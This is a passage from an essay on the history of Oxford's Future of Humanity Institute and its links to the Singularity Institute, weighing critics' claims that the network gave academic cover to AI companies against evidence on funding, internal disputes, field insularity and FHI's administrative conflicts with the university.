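Some critics think Oxford's influence did harm. Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, argues that Bostrom had turned "disreputable Silicon Valley transhumanism into mainstream analytic philosophy" by 2014. Other Oxford philosophers then developed his ideas into *longtermism*, the view that protecting the very long-run future is a moral priority. According to Crary, this lets AI companies present building AGI as philanthropy and play down the harm they do now. Crary adds that rich technologists fund the institutes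 behind these ideas and praise their research, while the institutes' academic standing makes the ideas look sound.

The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism, rationalism, longtermism and several related movements under the label "TESCREAL". At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a speaker stressed Bostrom's close ties to these movements. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, questions whether the label explains anything. Asterisk receives money from Open Philanthropy, a former donor to FHI, so it isn't neutral.

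The critics have a good case that the network was small and that its members vouched for one another. When Muehlhauser and Bostrom told general readers which two institutes were working most directly on the problem, they named their own. Tallinn donated to the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) and then helped found the Cambridge centre, so he helped create some of the university prestige that MIRI said it couldn't match.

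The argument about money is weaker for FHI before 2014. Its largest early donor, James Martin, had made his fortune in an earlier generation of computing, and in 2014 most of its budget still came from industrial and academic funders. Musk became a donor only after *Superintelligence* came out. Bostrom had been writing about superhuman AI since 1998, before either institute existed. If he made transhumanist ideas respectable, they were largely ideas he had held for years and didn't need to borrow from the Singularity Institute.

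People in the network also disagreed in public, which makes it less likely that they were providing cover. Hanson, an FHI associate whom Chalmers counted among the mild sceptics, argued against Yudkowsky for years. Armstrong, speaking at a Singularity Institute event, called a thesis he had partly named after Yudkowsky an oversimplification. But most of these disputes were about how likely the danger was or how quickly it would develop. Few people at either institute argued that the subject deserved less attention, as critics such as Mitchell believe.

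Peer review is a less convincing defence. Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken claim about experts appeared in a journal article in 2014. The journal's reviewers missed the error, which was found by Katja Grace, who had worked for MIRI and had access to the data.

Two later studies measured how closed the field is. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Universities were the most central institutions, and a small group of researchers with several affiliations connected the network, much as Shulman and Armstrong had earlier. The second study is provisional because its authors were still asking readers to check the data. Both studies'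 data begin after 2014, and insularity alone doesn't show that anyone was using a university's name as cover.

Other accounts suggest that universities mattered less than Crary thinks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes almost the opposite complaint, that the field built its own intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the field developed and spread its ideas through online communities, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. An Oxford affiliation helps most with the papers, and the Singularity Institute already had an online community in LessWrong.

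### Did the connection cost Oxford anything?

FHI's relations with Oxford's philosophy faculty were poor by the end, but there is little sign that the Singularity Institute was the reason. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Much of the joint work came out as technical reports, book chapters and conference papers, so it probably did little to raise FHI's standing with the faculty.

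Most of the complaints that Ough records are about administration. FHI's staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, and the faculty had to pay the bill. The staff had complaints of their own. One small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed the institute, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

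FHI's wider circle did more damage to its reputation. Critics later used Musk's enthusiasm against it. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major backer of effective altruism, collapsed in a fraud that also harmed his allies' reputations. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He had sent it to the Extropians mailing list, where he and Yudkowsky later came to know each other, four years before the Singularity Institute existed. Oxford had frozen FHI's hiring in late 2020, so neither scandal can have caused the freeze, though both may have made it harder to lift.
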